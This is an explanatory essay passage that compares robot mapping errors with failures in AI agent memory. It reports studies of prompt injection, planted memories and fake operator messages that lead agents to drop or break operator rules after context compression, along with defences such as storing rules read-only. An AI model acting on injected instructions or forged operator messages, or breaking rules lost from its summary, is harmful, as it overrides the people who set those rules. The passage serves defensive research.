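*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared checking at fixed intervals with checking after particular events. A small model did most of the work, and a larger one sometimes checked it or took over. In the event-based version, one monitor looked for signs that the small model was stuck, and another looked for milestones, points where the agent seemed to have completed a meaningful part of the task. The fixed-interval version called the larger model every 3, 5 or 7 steps, and the researchers reported only the best of these intervals.

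| | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Web tasks (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Best timer | 55.1%, $0.07 per task | 52.5%, $0.24 per task |
| Event-driven | 58.2%, $0.05 per task | 58.8%, $0.21 per task |

The difference on OSWorld is only about 11 tasks, which could be chance. The web result is stronger. Wei and colleagues suggest that a fixed interval works poorly on tasks of only about ten steps, because the checks come too early or too late.

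An agent still needs routine checks even if warning signs also trigger checks. The milestone monitor schedules routine checks by progress instead of step count, so it can catch an agent that is doing the wrong task without showing any warning signs. About four in ten of its alerts didn't match a milestone in the reference labels, but a false alert leads to only one unneeded check.

#### Reminders

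A reminder to check doesn't always lead to a check. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted how often seven models tested their work on command-line tasks. Without reminders, the models ran a recognizable check after 7% to 17% of the turns in which they edited something. Periodic reminders led to a check within two turns 65% to 81% of the time, and reminders after an edit led to one 58% to 72% of the time. If an agent acts on 70% of its reminders, q can't be higher than 0.7 even with a perfect check.

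More frequent reminders may also lower q. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) warns that a model learns to ignore a reminder that appears on every turn, and the system it describes limits how often reminders repeat. This is engineering advice, not a measured result, but it fits Anthropic's finding that a reminder placed just before an action stopped Mythos 5 far more often than one placed three turns earlier. Reminders may therefore work best right before a risky step.

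*Drift No More?* (2025) found that reminding models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced their drift from it. The drift also levelled off. If the harm from drift levels off too, long intervals between checks do less harm than the formula predicts. The experiment didn't compare different intervals, so it can't show which is best.

#### Making each check cheaper

An agent can check more often without using more resources overall if each check uses fewer. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that automatically gets a new view of the screen after it acts. With this feature removed, the agent asked to look more often, and each look took a separate model call. On 17 image-editing tasks, model calls rose from 331 to 513 and the estimated cost rose by 57%. By the interval formula, cutting the resources used per check to a quarter halves both the best interval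 and the total overhead per step.

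## What if the landmark itself is wrong or forged?

Checking more often helps only if the landmark is right. If it is wrong, each check can replace a correct belief with a false one. The robot or agent may have recorded the landmark badly, confused it with something similar, or kept using it after it had changed or stopped working. Someone may also have forged it.

### Landmarks stored in the wrong place

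If a robot's estimated pose is 40 cm off when it makes a new landmark, the software stores the landmark 40 cm off too.

Suppose the robot later returns with a correct position estimate, uncertain by 30 cm, and its camera is accurate to 10 cm. The landmark puts the robot 40 cm from its true position. This disagreement scores only 1.6 on the innovation test, so the gate accepts the reading, and the software moves the estimate 36 cm in the wrong direction. A second sighting increases the error to about 38 cm.

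The vSLAM software that Karlsson and colleagues patented also stores an uncertainty for each landmark, which helps. If it recorded a 40 cm uncertainty in the robot's position when the robot made the landmark, R rises from 100 to 1,700 and the same sighting moves the estimate by only 14 cm. But a robot that is 40 cm off usually makes several landmarks before anything corrects its position. If the software treats four of them as independent readings, together they move the estimate off by 27 cm.

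These four landmarks are all wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so the innovation test doesn't flag them while the robot drives among them. The error shows only when the robot returns to an older landmark, perhaps one near the dock. Even then, the software may not recognize it. In one standard method that Gammelli and colleagues describe, a reading outside the gate of every known landmark becomes a new landmark, so the map may show the same door frame twice.

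The software usually repairs such a map by recalculating it from the original measurements, so it has to keep those and not just the finished map. A pose graph stores the robot's past poses, along with the measured movements and recognized places that connect them. When the robot closes a loop, the software uses those measurements to recalculate all the poses, including the ones recorded while the robot was off course.

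### Notes written after a belief has gone wrong

Many agents keep only the finished map, in the form of notes or summaries that they later rewrite. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), mistakes in such a memory persist and accumulate, whereas a mistake in looking something up in a fixed database affects only that lookup.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memories that language models had written from long conversations. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The model wrote that Brown was building the academy with their help. About a fifth of the 400 memories were unsupported even after the researchers searched the earlier conversation for evidence.

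Liu and Zhao also followed memories through repeated rewriting. They counted how often a memory had the wrong time or status for an event, such as a plan recorded as something that had already happened.

| Model | Error | First version | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Wrong time | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| | Wrong status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Wrong time | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| | Wrong status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

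This is the closest thing in an agent's memory to odometry drift, because each round starts from the previous round's output. The set of memories changed between rounds, though, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Four rounds is also not many. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 50 interactions a day that goes through at least three rounds of summaries in a week.

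Keeping the original record seems to help agents as it helps robots. In a test reported in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept rewriting its memory reached 43.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when it added new entries without changing old ones and 76.6% when it used the raw records. In the clearest case, rewriting made an agent worse at the problems it had built its memory from.

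### Rules that disappear from the summary

A summary can also omit a rule, so that the agent's self-map no longer shows something the agent may not do. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with seven models and nine tasks. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the software compressed the history into a short summary, and then a user asked for something that would break the rule.

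No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After one round of compression, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given it. In a subset of runs where another model judged the summaries, there were no violations when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not.

Violations of a company's own rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Repeated compression increased violations further, to 78% after four rounds. Violations also rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, so the headline figure partly reflects how short the test required the summaries to be.

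Both the model that writes the summary and the model that acts on it affect how often the rule is broken, although Chen attributes the failure only to the first. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, the three models tested broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote it, the rate ranged from 33% to 93%, depending on the acting model. An agent that follows rules when using its own summaries may still break them when using another program's. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after summarizing its own history in the main test, but it broke one in 70% of 20 runs with the summarizer from LangMem, a software library for agent memory.

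### Two places that look alike

A landmark may be in the right place on the map and still mislead the robot if another landmark looks the same and the robot's software matches it to the wrong one. Roboticists call this perceptual aliasing. In a hotel corridor with identical doors, for example, if the software wrongly matches a door to one the robot passed earlier, it closes a loop that doesn't exist and bends the whole estimated path to make the two doors coincide.

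Tsintotas, Bampis and Gasteratos (2022), in *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, write that a false match can be fatal to a SLAM system, so a reliable system should produce few or no false matches. A missed match only lets drift continue until the next recognized place. Most systems therefore accept a match only when the evidence is strong. This makes sense in an apartment, where another landmark soon comes into view, but in a kilometre of mine tunnel a missed match may leave the robot without a correction for a long time.

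Strict matching can't remove every false match, so the software that calculates the final map needs a way to drop matches it has already accepted.

#### How robust optimization drops a match

Ordinary optimization looks for the map that minimizes the sum of squared errors, each measured in standard deviations. If 100 good matches are each off by about one standard deviation, they contribute about 100 to the total. A single false match that is off by 20 standard deviations contributes 400. The software can reduce the total by bending the map towards the false match, even though this makes many of the good ones fit worse.

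Robust optimization limits how much any match can contribute:

cost of a match = the smaller of error² and c²

With c = 3, the false match adds at most 9 to the total error, so bending the map to fit it doesn't help if that adds more than 9 elsewhere. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, show that this limit works like an on-off switch for each match. Leaving a match on adds its squared error to the total, turning it off adds c², and the software picks whichever is smaller.

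But false matches are often consistent with each other. As a robot drives down the corridor, it might produce 30 matches that all place it exactly one door too far along. Turning them all off adds a penalty of 270. If distorting the map to fit them adds only 200, the software keeps them. Lajoie and colleagues link the switches of neighbouring matches, so that when one turns out to be false, the software is more likely to reject the others. In their tests, this produced correct maps even when half the loop closures were false and strongly related.

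*TACO* (Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer, 2026) describes a faster method that can run while the robot is driving. The software tests each new match against the ones it has already accepted, and periodically reviews recent matches to remove any that don't fit. With up to half of the matches false, it succeeded in more than 90% of tests on flat maps and 83% on three-dimensional ones. The method relies on most matches being right, which is a reasonable assumption when errors are accidental.

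#### The right check on the wrong file

An agent makes a false match when it runs a sound check on the wrong thing. For example, it might edit one copy of a program and run the tests in another copy. If the tests pass, the result doesn't apply to the copy it edited. Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar error when it mistook a real company for part of its security exercise.

The simplest precaution is to record what each check looked at. If a test result includes the program's folder and version, ordinary code can compare them with the ones the agent edited. That is more reliable than asking the model whether the result seems to fit, because plausible evidence can mislead a model. Liu and Zhao gave models false memories that combined several true facts in a way the conversation didn't support. The models accepted 65% to 88% of these memories, but only 0% to 10% when the researchers replaced the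 plausible facts with irrelevant ones.

Liu and Zhao's results suggest that if agents copy SLAM's preference for missed matches over false ones and reject anything doubtful, they could reject many valid memories. When the researchers asked models to confirm four extra details of valid memories, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, though Qwen's barely changed.

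Losing a valid memory also harmed later answers about as much as distorting it. Compared with a correct memory, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed the memory. But a missing memory is probably safer than a false one if the agent knows it lacks the fact and can look it up or ask someone.

### Moved furniture and covered cameras

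A landmark can also become wrong after the robot records it. Karlsson and colleagues note that rearranging the furniture can make a fixed map unusable, which is one of their arguments for software that keeps updating its map as the robot drives.

A covered camera is a different problem because it may produce no wrong readings. The robot just stops recognizing things in part of its view. *Systems and methods for performing occlusion detection* (Fong, Meltzer and Rius, 2017) describes iRobot's patented way to detect this. The software divides the camera's view into regions and counts how often SLAM finds or uses features in each one. If it has used nothing from a region over a set number of images, it treats that region as blocked. In some versions, it alerts the owner once the blocked regions cover a certain share of the view, between 30% and 75%.

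The method works for smears that blur the image as well as for opaque blockages. A blank wall could also register as a blockage, but it moves through the view as the robot drives, while a smear stays in the same part of the image. Counting over many images should therefore separate the two fairly well.

Agents could use a similar count. If a search tool normally returns something for most queries and has returned nothing for the last thirty, the tool may be broken. Without such a count, an agent can mistake a failed query for a real answer. For example, an inventory tool that returns an empty list after losing its connection gives the same result as it would for an empty storeroom. The agent could also try a query with a known answer, such as an item it has just counted. These ideas are inferred from the robot design and still need testing on agents.

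Stale information is harder to detect, because an old document looks just as it did when it was correct. One common idea is to trust memories less as they age. In the design by Lam and colleagues, a memory's weight falls with the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it:

weight = exp(−(time since last retrieval / η)^κ)

The constants η and κ set how fast and in what pattern the weight falls. The agent deletes or archives a memory when its weight gets too low. This is a sensible way to clear out unused memories, but a poor test of whether they are still true. An agent that looks up an old price every day would keep restarting the decay, so the price would always seem current. Measuring the decay from the agent's last check with the supplier would avoid that.

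An agent can also get the latest version and still not use it, as in the state drift that Fan and colleagues studied. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 memory set-ups and found that when the set-ups failed, the evidence was available about ten times as often as it was missing.

### Forged anchors

The faults described so far are accidental, and the defences against them rely on errors being fairly rare or inconsistent with one another. An attacker can create a lot of false evidence that is all consistent.

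Satellite navigation is a good anchor for a vehicle because its errors don't grow with distance. But an attacker can spoof it by transmitting counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. A sudden jump of several kilometres would fail the innovation test, but a gradual shift might pass because each false reading is close to an estimate that earlier false readings have already moved. The vehicle's wheel and inertial sensors don't use the satellite signals, so they can expose the shift once it exceeds their own drift.

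*Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (Holden, Dayoub et al., 2026) measured how well standard methods handle false reports from robots. It simulated five moon rovers from different operators, each reporting its own path and its sightings of the others. One or two gave false reports that supported a made-up path, perhaps to hide a trip into a forbidden zone.

Two widely used robust methods rejected only about 6% of the false measurements. In a simple example with three rovers, accepting one rover's four forged measurements means dropping only two true sightings. Software that tries to keep as many measurements as possible therefore keeps the forged ones and drops the true ones.

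Holden and colleagues instead judge each rover as a whole. Their software searches for a group of rovers whose sightings fit each other's reported paths but conflict with those of the rovers outside it. It then ignores all data from the rovers outside the group. When the sightings included both distance and direction, this rejected 90% of the false measurements. With direction alone and two rovers coordinating false reports, it rejected 65%. The method assumes that no more than half the rovers are unreliable, so a large enough group of rovers sending false reports could defeat it.

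#### Planted memories and injected instructions

Attackers can forge an agent's anchors by planting false memories or by hiding instructions in the documents it reads (prompt injection). Having many sound memories doesn't necessarily protect the agent. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made every tested model worse at using its tools, and the effect could be close to its maximum even when only a small share of the memories were biased.

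Chen tested injected text that tries to make the summarizer leave out a rule. A fixed version of the attack led to violations in 28% of runs, no more than the 30% from ordinary compression, although it affected some models that had otherwise kept the rule. Attacks chosen separately for each model were much stronger, raising violations on the five tasks with company rules from 85% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 40% to 85% for GLM-5.1 and from 40% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lower figure in each pair comes from a long document with no instruction to the summarizer, so much of the damage came from the amount of text.

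The best defence in these tests was to store the rule's exact wording where the summarizer couldn't change it. The software put the rule back after every compression, using about 47 tokens. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, with or without the fixed attacks. In a separate test with three models, agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. Labelling outside text as untrusted didn't help, because a label can't restore a rule that the summary has lost.

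The defence did fail against a fake operator message that cancelled the rule. The agent violated the rule in 17% of runs, or 10% when the stored rule also included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it. An agent that receives everything as text can't be certain whether a message came from the real operator. Chen therefore argues that rule changes should arrive through a separate channel that an attacker can't write to.

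### Provenance, read-only records and agreement

Recording where a belief came from makes it possible to trace an error and remove everything based on it. It also lets an agent reject a whole source, as Holden and colleagues do with rovers. But the record may be incomplete. Liu and Zhao studied two sets of memories, and 42.5% of the memories in one and 51% in the other had citations that didn't fully support them. Yet a search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of these, so a strict rule against poorly cited memories would have discarded many true ones.

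Having a model check each memory before storing it is still a weak safeguard. Even with the wider search and the most detailed check, the three models let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported memories.

Read-only records have better evidence behind them, both from Chen's stored rules and from the agent that did best with raw records. They prevent later rewrites from spreading an error, but they also preserve any original error, such as a false instruction like the ones in Anthropic's security tests, so someone still needs a secure way to add a correction.

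Adding more anchors doesn't help much either if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each anchor is wrong 10% of the time. In the independent case, the chance that all of them are wrong falls tenfold with each new one. Now suppose half of that 10% comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty database that they all read. With s for the chance of the shared fault and u for each anchor's chance of being wrong without it, the chance that all n are wrong is:

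s + (1 − s) × uⁿ

Here s is 5% and u is about 5.3%.

| Number of anchors | Independent: all wrong | Shared cause: all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

With the shared cause, a second anchor nearly halves the risk, but more anchors barely reduce it further because it can't fall below 5%. Reducing the shared fault to 1% helps far more. If each anchor is still wrong 10% of the time overall, two anchors are both wrong only 1.8% of the time. The table also understates the advantage of independent anchors, which will often contradict each other when they are all wrong, while anchors that share a faulty database all give the same wrong answer.

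Some shared causes are harder to spot than a common database. In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train and evaluate agents may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then score well in both training and evaluation for the same wrong reason.
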